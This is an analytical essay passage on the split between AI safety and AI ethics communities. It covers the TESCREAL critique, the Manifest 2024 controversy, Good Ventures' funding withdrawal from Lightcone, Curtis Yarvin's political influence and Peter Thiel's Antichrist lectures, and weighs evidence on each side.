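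The resemblance to eugenics also weakens by the end of the argument. Gebru said she had found a "direct link" in the work of Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who helped to popularise the term AGI and hoped to create beings superior to humans. Eugenicists also wanted superior beings, but eugenics was monstrous because governments sterilised and killed people they considered unfit, and building a computer program involves nothing of the kind. Gebru's strongest evidence of present harm is about labour. She described Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing output for ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. That is a serious charge against OpenAI, but it does not depend on any link to eugenics.

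### Objections and replies

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, conceded that the acronym was useful for naming assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Both assume that AI will transform the world soon and that its descendants may spread across the stars, and an outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel baffling.

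Brennan mainly objected that Torres treats people who accept one of the ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Torres also emphasizes thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many deaths, but Brennan found little evidence that anyone acts on them. Large EA funders divide their money between helping present and future people. Some left-wing transhumanists also objected that the label hides the progressive wing of each of these philosophies.

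Torres had already answered part of this at the Truthdig event, arguing that the doomers and the enthusiasts share one vision of utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, so their disagreement is within the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru added that she and Torres had chosen a single acronym because the movements share members and conferences. Torres later defended the framework in an encyclopedia article, *TESCREAL*, as a way to study the root causes of the AGI race, while other critics study its consequences.

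The replies work for leaders such as Bostrom, who fit most of the seven labels, but not for the many people who hold only one or two of the views. People who attend the same conferences may still disagree.

Brennan also overreached by claiming that the real disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. By Brennan's own account, someone who accepts that estimate but is not a longtermist might give climate change a little more priority, while a longtermist who accepts it should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

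### The pause letter

Relations between AI safety and AI ethics were already bad before Bostrom's email and the paper. In November 2022 Gebru published an essay in *Wired* accusing effective altruists of promoting a dangerous kind of "AI safety". Some of the people she criticised wanted to work with her. The EA Forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* called researchers like Gebru natural allies and said they deserved as much support as possible, while noting that she had dismissed "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit" on Twitter.

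On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society.

The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others, as evidence that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Gebru objected that the paper had argued nearly the opposite, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. One of the paper's main points was that people cause harm by claiming that language models have such intelligence.

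Gebru and her co-authors published a reply. She later summarised it as a call for attention to synthetic text that pollutes public information, exploited and displaced workers, the use of AI against refugees at borders, and false accusations caused by face recognition. Gebru wanted companies to disclose their training data and to use people's work only with consent, and thought that existing agencies could regulate much of this. None of these demands conflicts with a pause, so the two groups could in principle have written a joint letter, but they would have had to agree on why AI was dangerous.

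Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research were. They took 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and looked at who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

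The gap may be narrower than the 83% figure implies. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The study's separate figures for safety and ethics also produce exactly 83% if every collaborator is counted as one or the other, which suggests that the calculation left out these mixed authors or assigned them to one field. People usually write with others who use the same methods, so the study cannot show how much of the separation came from hostility. It also cannot show whether the separation grew after 2023.

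### Why AI ethics researchers refused to cooperate

The most widely shared reason was a conflict of priorities. Critics argued that talk of extinction took money and attention from people whom AI was already harming. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had no part in the TESCREAL paper, said that the pause letter presented a speculative version of each danger it named and left out the version already hurting people. Roytburg and Miller treat this "distraction argument" as one of two basic tensions between the fields. The other is engineers' complaint that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague to build into a system. It is less clear whether the distraction was real. The EA Forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* argued that it probably was not. But the belief that it was real was enough to make cooperation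 seem not worthwhile.

Corporate ties were nearly as important to the break. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher, described the AI boom as a continuation of the big technology companies' assault on privacy and other rights, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023). She suspected that warnings about extinction were meant to divert attention from what those companies were doing. Gebru pointed to Musk, who signed the pause letter and started his own AI company the same year, and to OpenAI, which asked Congress for regulation and then talked of leaving the European Union over regulation there. This was a strong reason to distrust the companies, but a weaker one for refusing to work with academics and nonprofits that wanted to slow them down.

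Gebru herself was most concerned about funding. She had heard the case for working on AI risk more than ten years earlier and thought it ridiculous, but she could ignore it while its supporters were on the fringe. That changed, she said, when effective altruists came to be "at the forefront of all of the funding". She cited the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic had received from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. She said she wrote with Torres because she felt that these people were preventing her from doing her job.

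Racism and eugenics gave the refusal its moral force, but they seem to have hardened the rift more than they caused it. Gebru had disliked effective altruism for years before she worked on the paper, and said she was surprised to find a direct link to eugenics. Her *Wired* essay came out before Bostrom's email, and the reply to the pause letter focused on present harms. But the accusation later spread to people who had nothing to do with the forums. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whom Gebru had known for years, wrote about the danger of rogue AI and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2023).

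## Manifest 2024: the invited speakers, the people who stayed away and the funders

In June 2024 *The Guardian* applied the TESCREAL label to a group of conferences at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. Its main example was Manifest, a festival about prediction markets. The reporters, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, wrote that Manifest had given a platform to racists and eugenicists, and that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX wanted its money back from Lightcone. Two days before the article appeared, one of the largest funders of AI safety had announced that it would stop funding some of its grantees. People on the EA Forum were soon discussing the guests and the grants together, although the main funding decisions came before the article.

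### The festival and its guests

Manifest ran from 7 to 9 June and drew about 600 people. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, organised it with two colleagues. Their website listed 57 speakers, including the election forecaster Nate Silver, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Robin Hanson and several AI safety researchers. Sessions included one on Aristotle's *Metaphysics* and a debate on whether to pause AI development. Between sessions, people wrestled, danced and sang karaoke.

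*The Guardian* objected to a handful of the speakers. Richard Hanania was the best known, and the others included:

- Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who published a paper called "Defending Eugenics" in 2018.
- Razib Khan, a writer on genetics. *The New York Times* dropped him as a columnist in 2015, a day after announcing his appointment, when Gawker reported that he had contributed to far-right websites.
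- Stephen Hsu, a physicist who resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after campus groups accused him of promoting scientific racism.
- Brian Chau, a campaigner for faster AI development, who had called the United States a "Black supremacist" country.

An attendee defended them in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024). The attendee explained that Anomaly uses "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices such as screening embryos, not forced sterilisation. The difference is important, but Anomaly chose the word for his own title, so it was reasonable for reporters to repeat it.

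The defence of Khan is weaker. Quillette complained that the reporters had attacked him for where he published rather than what he wrote, but one of the items was a letter to the white-nationalist site VDare about the threat of the United States becoming "more genetically and culturally Mexican". The attendee played down Chau's false statement that George Floyd had been a domestic abuser by pointing to Floyd's conviction for armed robbery. That is a different crime, and it doesn't support what Chau said about Black supremacy.

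### What the newspaper got wrong

Wilson and Winston did make mistakes. They described Manifund, a grant programme that Chen had started, as a prediction market run by Manifold. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, listed four more errors on Twitter:

- No FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven.
- He was not the registered agent of the company that owned it.
- That company belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit, and not to Lightcone.
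- He had never received the request for comment that the reporters said he had not answered.

According to Quillette, the newspaper took nearly two days to make the necessary corrections.

None of these five points concerns the speakers. A Manifest representative told *The Guardian* that the organisers knew some guests had expressed views "considered controversial", but had not invited them to talk about race and IQ. The newspaper's central claim about the guest list therefore still holds after the corrections. The organisers had knowingly invited several people with a record of racist statements or of support for some form of eugenics, though these were a small minority of the 57.

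### Hanania's record

In August 2023 HuffPost revealed that Hanania had written for white-supremacist publications in the early 2010s under the name Richard Hoste. *Hanania's defense* (Jonathan M. Katz, 2023) quotes some of the articles. As Hoste, Hanania proposed forcibly sterilising everyone with an IQ below 90. He had earlier called Black people "a race with an IQ of 85", so by his own figures the policy would have applied to more than half of them. He also opposed "race-mixing" and drew on a speech by the neo-Nazi William Pierce.

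Hanania answered with an essay about how he had left extremism behind. His defenders often point out that he wrote the articles more than ten years before Manifest and now spends much of his time mocking the populist right.

This does not cover what Hanania wrote in May 2023, three months before HuffPost exposed him. A Black district attorney had just charged Daniel Penny, a white man, over the death of Jordan Neely, a Black man whom Penny had choked on the New York subway. Hanania tweeted that "these people are animals", whether they harassed passengers or wore suits. Katz read this as open racism. When asked about the tweet after Manifest, Hanania said he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them. He admitted he knew how it looked and called it unthinking.

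His explanation is possible, but he had also called for more "policing, incarceration and surveillance of black people", which is not ambiguous. The organisers could not have known that he would defend race science in 2026, but the HuffPost article and the tweets were already public.

### How Chen chose the guests

Chen himself invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests and took responsibility for them. He considered whether a person was notable, had something interesting to share and would enjoy Manifest, and whether attendees would enjoy hearing from them. He cared more about what speakers could add than about whether they had "skeletons in their closet", and partly credited an essay by Alexander for this approach. He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful and would not have invited him based on those alone, but he thought better of Hanania's longer writing and had worked with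 him.

Chen also had a reason specific to prediction markets, which need people who disagree to bet against each other. He noted that many markets have more right-wing than left-wing users, and he hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that the other side was human. This is a good reason to invite conservatives, but it hardly supports choosing Hanania, who had proposed sterilising people, when plenty of other conservatives bet on elections and have no such record.

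TracingWoodgrains, the former moderator of The Motte and also a speaker, made a better case for Hanania himself. He said that some of what Hanania had written about race and trans people was insensitive or offensive. But Hanania had publicly championed prediction markets and regularly told his mostly right-wing readers where they were wrong. He had also praised TracingWoodgrains's defence of surrogacy and interviewed him about his sexuality and leaving Mormonism. TracingWoodgrains argued that while the left sees Hanania as making far-right ideas respectable, the far right sees him as promoting open borders and concern for animals.

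That may be true of Hanania's effect on his own readers. But he could have kept influencing them without speaking at Manifest, so the argument supports reading and debating him more than it supports inviting him.

### An attendee's account

The most detailed criticism from someone who was there is *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), an anonymous post on the EA Forum. The writer had also attended LessOnline, Lightcone's conference for bloggers, and a "summer camp" held between the two events. They had a great time, found people extremely friendly and thought *The Guardian*'s article was flawed. But they agreed with the article that the organisers had invited a lot of "problematic people".

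The writer, who was not an expert, applied the label of eugenics or human biodiversity to eight special guests, not counting Alexander or Hsu. That figure covers both LessOnline and Manifest, so it should not be read as eight of Manifest's 57 special guests.

According to the writer, these guests changed the audience because some people came mainly to hear them. These attendees would mention an interest in "demographics", or use a slur, to see how a stranger reacted. Curtis Yarvin did not attend Manifest but held an afterparty at his house. The writer said it drew nearly everyone from the three events who seemed "vaguely racist", along with many who were just curious, including some well-known members of the community. The writer thought the talk about race there was not much worse than at Manifest after midnight, but that hostility to trans people was much stronger.

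This is one person's impression. In a separate EA Forum thread, about the *Guardian* article, one commenter guessed that more than 10% of attendees were curious about human biodiversity or would join a discussion of it. Another replied that they would happily discuss it too, though they thought many of its claims were bunk. Counting the people willing to discuss human biodiversity would therefore overstate how many believed in it.

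Even so, the account points to a weakness in Chen's criteria. He judged guests one at a time, and although each might have seemed worth hearing, several together could attract an audience that none would have drawn alone.

### Evaporative cooling

A couple of months before the festival, Chen and his colleagues discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen wanted to avoid "evaporative cooling". In physics, the fastest molecules escape from a liquid first, so the rest are slower on average and the liquid cools. Yudkowsky applied the idea to groups in 2007. When a group becomes embarrassing or unpleasant, its moderate members tend to leave first, so the group becomes more extreme on average even if nobody changes their mind.

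Some invented numbers show how this could happen at a festival. Suppose 60 of 600 attendees, or 10%, come mainly to talk about race and IQ. If 100 of the others dislike this and stay home the next year, the same 60 people make up 12% of the remaining 500. If the festival's reputation then attracts 30 more people like them, their share rises to 17%. Some of the people who tolerated 10% may then leave too.

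Chen's remedy was to invite people who were "warm, kind and gracious" to balance the others. He thought the AI safety researchers Katja Grace and Joe Carlsmith, among others, had filled this role well, and that he could have gone further.

A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank wrote on the EA Forum that he would normally have been enthusiastic about Manifest, but stayed away because of guests like Hanania. He wanted to talk about forecasting rather than help "balance out" such people.

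The forecaster at first overstated his case by claiming that Hanania considered they/them pronouns worse than genocide. Other readers pointed out that Hanania had called his own priorities "deranged" in the essay in question. The forecaster apologised for misreading it but still did not want Hanania in any community he belonged to.

The remedy is hard to apply, as his refusal shows, because it depends on the people most likely to leave. Each one who stays away also makes the job less attractive to the next. One of the organisers replied that Manifest was a big tent, and that people who wanted to talk only about forecasting could do so. TracingWoodgrains thought Manifest would benefit from having the forecaster there, but would rather he stayed away if he would come only without Hanania.

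Nobody knows how many others made the same choice. When the organisers asked attendees whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend, the average answer was 9.0 out of 10, but the survey left out people who had stayed away. The anonymous critic, the kind of moderate attendee who would be expected to leave under the theory, said they would probably go again. The case shows how evaporative cooling could start at Manifest, but there is no good evidence that it went far.

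### The FTX estate's claim

The dispute over FTX arose from the exchange's bankruptcy. Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and its estate then tried to recover money for its creditors. The estate's claim did not depend on whom Lighthaven hosted.

The FTX estate wanted about $5 million from Lightcone. Lightcone said FTX had given it about $4 million in grants, nearly all of which it had spent before FTX collapsed, mostly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a shared office. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit while Lightcone was arranging to buy the hotel that became Lighthaven. The estate alleged that the deposit was a loan Lightcone had never repaid, and that much of one grant had also gone into the hotel. Lightcone denied using FTX money for the purchase and said it had never owned the deposit. According to the estate's own complaint, a company owned by Jaan Tallinn,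 a co-founder of Skype, had lent $20 million to cover the price and the renovations.

*The Guardian* said in its headline that Bankman-Fried had "funded a group with racist ties". He had certainly funded Lightcone, but the claim of "racist ties" was weak because the guests in question were mostly Manifest's, and Manifest was Lightcone's paying customer.

Lightcone later settled with the estate, and Tallinn provided $1.7 million to help, partly as an advance on future donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes much of his money, and he gives Lightcone only half of what the fund recommends until he has recovered $1.29 million.

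### Why Good Ventures withdrew

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has funded most of the grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a research and grantmaking organisation that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

On 14 June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that received less than 5% of its annual grants. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It also said that it, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It did not mention reputation or rationalists.

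Moskovitz said much more in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, an EA Forum post. Habryka suggested that the foundation was avoiding grants that might hurt the couple's public reputation or were "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz first called this "basically right" and added that such grants also hurt effective altruism's brand. He withdrew the comment when readers thought he meant only public relations. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence mattered too, and that they limited him more than money did.

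Moskovitz wrote that rationalists actively "make room" for fringe opinions through their "decoupling norms", his term for the habit of judging a claim apart from its speaker. His example was a recent EA Forum post, which readers thought was probably about Manifest. He did not want to learn that somebody he loathed had been given a platform and then "discover I paid for the platform". Elsewhere in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, he said the decoupling norm had become "a kind of purity test" that admitted people with extreme opinions as long as they held one true contrarian view. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm.

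Some people suggested that he could give money to an independent organisation and let it choose the grantees. He had once proposed this himself, but his staff persuaded him that critics would still blame him. In San Francisco, for example, many people resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he had not voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

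Habryka replied that a funder should judge Lightcone by its effect on the risk from AI, and that refusing to fund a whole community was extreme. He also argued that other wealthy donors had come to AI safety because people in the field were willing to pursue strange or unpopular ideas. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders, but neither man had figures to support his view. Lightcone has since named the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb among those who gave to it or recommended it. This is some evidence for Habryka's view, but nobody can count the donors whom the same ideas put off.

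Habryka gave a fuller account on a podcast described in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He believed Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he thought, a project had to be obviously safe, not just low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

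Moskovitz's own comments are the best evidence that the rationalists' tolerance for offensive speakers cost them money. Good Ventures may have had other reasons too, since it also dropped work on insect welfare and on whether AI systems could have moral status. Moskovitz worried that the work on moral status would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what they had dropped, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

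### What Lightcone lost

Open Philanthropy had once funded most of Lightcone's work. An early pair of grants, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, totaled $4.5 million over two years. The next pair, in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023), totaled $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else.

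Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding part of Lightcone's work a year before the controversy over Manifest. Habryka had a strong sense that his grantmakers thought his projects to help other donors give money away were a waste of time, which suggests that reputation was not the main reason for the decision.

| Event | Date | Money involved | Link to Manifest 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's exit grant | 2023 | Future support for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong | None, since it came a year earlier |
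| Good Ventures' withdrawal | Announced 14 June 2024 | Future support for LessWrong, among other things | Probably not a cause |
| FTX estate's claim | Before the *Guardian* article | About $5 million already paid | None |

Good Ventures made its announcement five days after the festival ended and had already told the affected grantees, so it had very likely decided earlier. The announcement also came before *The Guardian*'s article. The first Manifest, in 2023, may have influenced the decision, since Hanania attended that one too.

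Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, later wrote that because Good Ventures withdrew, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Rose thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. Lightcone therefore lost the chance of a renewal, though it was never guaranteed one. At the 2023 rate, the part for LessWrong and new projects would have been worth about $1.3 million a year.

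Lightcone replaced the money mainly with donations from individuals, plus grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2025, the EA Infrastructure Fund. In 2025 it needed $3.1 million in donations and raised almost exactly that. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, $0.4 million covered Lighthaven's loss for the year, and $1 million paid mortgage interest left over from 2024. Tallinn's grants fell by half, which made the fundraising harder. The FTX settlement and Good Ventures' withdrawal were unrelated, but both put pressure on the same budget.

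In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider funding some of the work it had dropped, including research on AI systems' moral status and AI policy work by people right of centre. A few weeks later, Lightcone said it still appeared to be on a blacklist. It warned that it would have to close and sell Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million for 2026, and it needed $2 million to continue as before.

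### Who can use Lighthaven

When Lightcone opened Lighthaven to outside groups, it said in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* that it would rent to a wide variety of people to cover its costs, and charge less for projects it considered good for the world. After the *Guardian* article, someone from Lightcone said that it would rent to almost anyone who paid enough, barring exceptional circumstances, and did not endorse all its customers. The same person said Lightcone might even host teams from companies building advanced AI, despite personally condemning those companies' actions more than anyone else's.

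A venue can reasonably claim to be neutral about customers who pay full price, but Lightcone gives discounts to projects it approves of. The same person said that Lightcone had made money on Manifest but thought the festival was great and would be willing to subsidise it, which makes it harder to treat Manifest as just another customer.

The policy also upset some people who did not object to Manifest. Several donors regretted their gifts when they heard that AI companies could rent the campus, because they had given money to protect humanity from the AI those companies were building.

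Manifest returned in 2025. Its organisers do not seem to have published a new rule about whom they invite, and Lightcone does not seem to have changed its hosting policy. More than 600 people came to LessOnline that year. Lightcone later named Yudkowsky, Alexander and Scott Aaronson among the writers who came, but none of the five speakers listed above. It named only a few of the best-known guests, so its list is weak evidence about who else came.

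Some clients have used Lightcone's services while distancing themselves from it. In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how to reform the Democratic Party. When Lightcone described the project to donors, the report's team asked it to add a disclaimer. The team said they had hired Lightcone only because it could build a good website quickly, and that hiring it did not imply support for its other activities or "philosophical views".

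## Neoreaction near government and AI safety's alliances

Curtis Yarvin held a party after Manifest in 2024, but his most important readers that year were elsewhere. In January 2025 he attended a Washington gala for Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Politico reported that he was "an informal guest of honor" there. By then neoreaction had almost disappeared as a movement, and Yarvin seems to have stopped using the name.

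### Why the movement faded after 2016

Ten years after his rebuttal, Alexander called the movement "stillborn" in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* He thought it had never been more than a few hundred people who spent too much time online and played at being monarchists.

He mainly blamed Trump for neoreaction's collapse. Neoreactionaries believed that ordinary people were easily swayed by left-wing demagogues and that competent elites should rule. That was a plausible direction for conservatism in 2013, just after Mitt Romney's campaign, but three years later conservatives united behind a populist who attacked elites and experts.

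The alt-right then attracted the young people who wanted a more shocking conservatism than Republicans in Congress offered. It spread through jokes and cartoon frog memes, while neoreactionaries wrote 10,000-word essays full of statistics. Some neoreactionaries changed their label early enough to keep a little influence.

Alexander also thought that better movements had taken over neoreaction's few good ideas. People who noticed that the United States had stopped building things could now campaign for more housing, or study why progress had slowed, without supporting monarchy. "Effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development, kept Nick Land's excitement about technology and dropped his racial theories. Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine had also made autocrats look less competent, although Alexander admitted that a few bad years for dictators might not settle the matter.

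His account fits the small numbers in the LessWrong surveys, but he gave no figures for the years after 2016. He was also tired of the subject, which he blamed for years of harassment, and he tentatively concluded that engaging with neoreaction had not been worth it.

He was right that the movement had gone nowhere, but its founder, Yarvin, started a newsletter, Gray Mirror, in 2020 and changed his pitch. Yarvin now praised democracy because voters could use it to install a leader strong enough to control the oligarchs. Alexander considered this the same belief in one-man rule, repackaged for the Trump era.

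### Yarvin's readers in politics and business

Several people close to the two Trump administrations have read Yarvin with interest. How far he influenced them is harder to establish.

| Reader | Evidence of a link | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House | Politico reported in 2017 that he read Yarvin's blog and that the two communicated through an intermediary | Yarvin denied any contact |
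| JD Vance, vice-president | He praised Yarvin in 2021 and repeated one of his best-known proposals | An adviser told CNN that they had met "like once" |
| Michael Anton, whom Trump appointed director of policy planning at the State Department | He and Yarvin discussed in 2021 how a president could seize emergency powers | Anton described the plan as using power unlawfully, and Yarvin disagreed |
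| Marc Andreessen, an investor and informal adviser to Trump | He has spoken approvingly of Yarvin | He wrote that people can read Yarvin without becoming monarchists |
| Peter Thiel, an investor and Republican donor | His firm put money into Yarvin's company | He told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that he did not think Yarvin's ideas would work |

Vance is the clearest case. In a 2012 talk Yarvin proposed to "Retire All Government Employees", or RAGE. In 2021 Vance advised Trump to fire every midlevel bureaucrat, "replace them with our people" and defy the courts if they objected. Vance's proposal clearly resembles Yarvin's, but it contradicts Yarvin's early theory that the state grows without limit because politicians reward their supporters. Many Republicans disliked the civil service before they had heard of Yarvin, so nobody can say how much he influenced the administration's conduct.

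No public evidence shows that any of these men came to Yarvin through LessWrong or Slate Star Codex. They could have found him through his blog, his investors or the right-wing talk shows where he has been a regular guest. Robin Hanson's debate with him and Alexander's summary of neoreaction made Yarvin better known in his early years, so the rationalists may have helped him a little, but he did not reach people in government through them.

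### Thiel's money and his lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel connects Yarvin and Yudkowsky more directly than anyone else, because he funded both men's work. According to a book about OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he began funding Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI, in 2005. The next year the two men and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Yudkowsky later introduced Thiel to two founders of DeepMind, who needed money to start the company. Thiel's venture capital firm also invested in Tlon, which Yarvin co-founded in 2013 to develop his software.

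This money shows only that Yarvin and Yudkowsky both interested Thiel, who likes unusual thinkers, though critics often cite it as a sign that the two were on the same side. Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. In September 2025 he gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. *The Washington Post* obtained recordings. Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he added Nick Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

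Thiel's argument went roughly like this:

1. According to the Bible, people will be promising "peace and safety" just before disaster comes. Thiel concludes that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering protection from it.
2. People who fear AI or climate change warn of catastrophe and demand global rules to prevent it.
3. Those rules would lead to a single world government.
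4. That government would halt science and become totalitarian.

The third step is the weakest. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop every company from racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries have signed treaties against biological weapons without merging into one state. But he also wants governments to enforce the treaty, by force if necessary. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Worrying about a treaty like that is reasonable, but banning one technology is still very different from ending science.

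An analysis in Fortune (2026) noted that Thiel has spent years bringing technology founders and conservative Christians together. When he calls AI safety researchers servants of the Antichrist, he turns a policy disagreement into a religious one for an audience that AI safety groups also want to persuade.

### Alexander's case against Yarvin in 2025

In May 2025 Alexander published *Moldbug Sold Out*, a response to a hostile article about Yarvin by the journalist Cathy Young. Yarvin's fans had answered Young that his early posts already explained how to stop a dictator from going mad. Alexander agreed that they did, but accused Yarvin of having since betrayed the ideas in them.

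Early on, Yarvin regarded fascism and communism as the most malignant forms of democracy, and warned that right-wing populism could end in another Hitler. His remedy was neocameralism, a system in which shareholders could dismiss the ruler and residents could move to competing states. He also insisted that the ruler must never have won power in a political contest. Every weapon would have a cryptographic lock so that the shareholders' board could disable the guns of anyone who resisted.

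Trump's government has none of these safeguards. Alexander collected 16 tests from Yarvin's old posts, most of them for features that Yarvin had called essential, and judged that the administration passed none.

The score is partly a joke. The tests include whether reactionary blogs escape hostile attention and whether the regime controls its weapons with cryptography, so no government would do well. But the main criticism is sound, because Yarvin cannot reassure people about a strongman by pointing to safeguards he does not have.

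Alexander also answered Yarvin's favourite recent argument, that companies such as Apple are really monarchies and work better than governments. He said a chief executive cannot simply keep the shareholders' profits, because the courts and the police would intervene, but a president commands the police. Countries divide power to solve this problem, and companies can do without such divisions only because they operate inside a country that has solved it.

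He acknowledged that Yarvin might secretly hate Trump but feel obliged to support whoever rules, as some of the early posts recommend. He thought Yarvin had more likely despaired of the country and compromised.

Written at the height of Yarvin's influence, the essay clearly rejects his politics. But Alexander still called the early posts "genuinely interesting" and wished that neoreactionaries had kept the good parts, much as he had told Topher Brennan in 2014. The essay shows no sign that he had given up looking for good ideas in bad company, a habit some readers disliked.

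### The forum history after Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than a hundred million views within a day, and reporters and members of Congress began to ask who these people were.

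Eight days later Ian Duncan (2026), a software engineer, answered in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that nobody could judge the warning without knowing the subculture behind it, whose former members now work at the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. He wrote that this community had incubated "race science, and an affection for autocracy". He also described workshops that some participants considered coercive, and a breakaway group whose members had been linked to six deaths. His introduction describes Yarvin as a blogger whose ideas had come to fruition in the vice-president's office.

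Duncan was right that trust matters, because most people cannot test claims about future AI and have to consider who is making them. But he found many of his examples by tracing connections from a room of rationalists at a winter ceremony, and almost any group looks sinister if someone traces its connections far enough. Yudkowsky had rejected neoreaction, and Alexander wrote the best-known rebuttal of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who never belonged to the forums, has also given a similar warning about AI for years, so its credibility does not depend on the rationalists' reputation.

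The next day, Maréchal (2026) went further in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. She described a "technofascist" worldview with two main components, "the AI Cult and the Dark Enlightenment", and drew on Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument. In her account, believers want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by a few billionaires. Her main example was Elon Musk.

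Her description fits some investors much better than the people warning about AI. Musk called Coxon's resignation a "psy-op", and Thiel had cast Yudkowsky as a type of Antichrist. Both camps expect AI to transform the world, but a theory that groups people who want to ban superintelligence with people racing to build it cannot explain why they are fighting. Maréchal's complaint that officials treat the industry's forecasts as settled fact is stronger, and it does not depend on neoreaction.

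Both essays are evidence of AI safety's reputation. A congressional aide who looked up Coxon's movement that month could easily have found race science and Yarvin on the same page as the warning.

### Attacks over cults, sex, money and hype

Most other prominent attacks in 2025 and 2026 had different grounds. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, presented the movement as a church, with Yudkowsky's essays as its scripture and its workshops as a place of conversion, and accused its institutions of failing to hold people to account. Some details are wrong. Kleske wrote that Lightcone bought Lighthaven with about $3 million in crowdfunding, but Jaan Tallinn's company lent the money.

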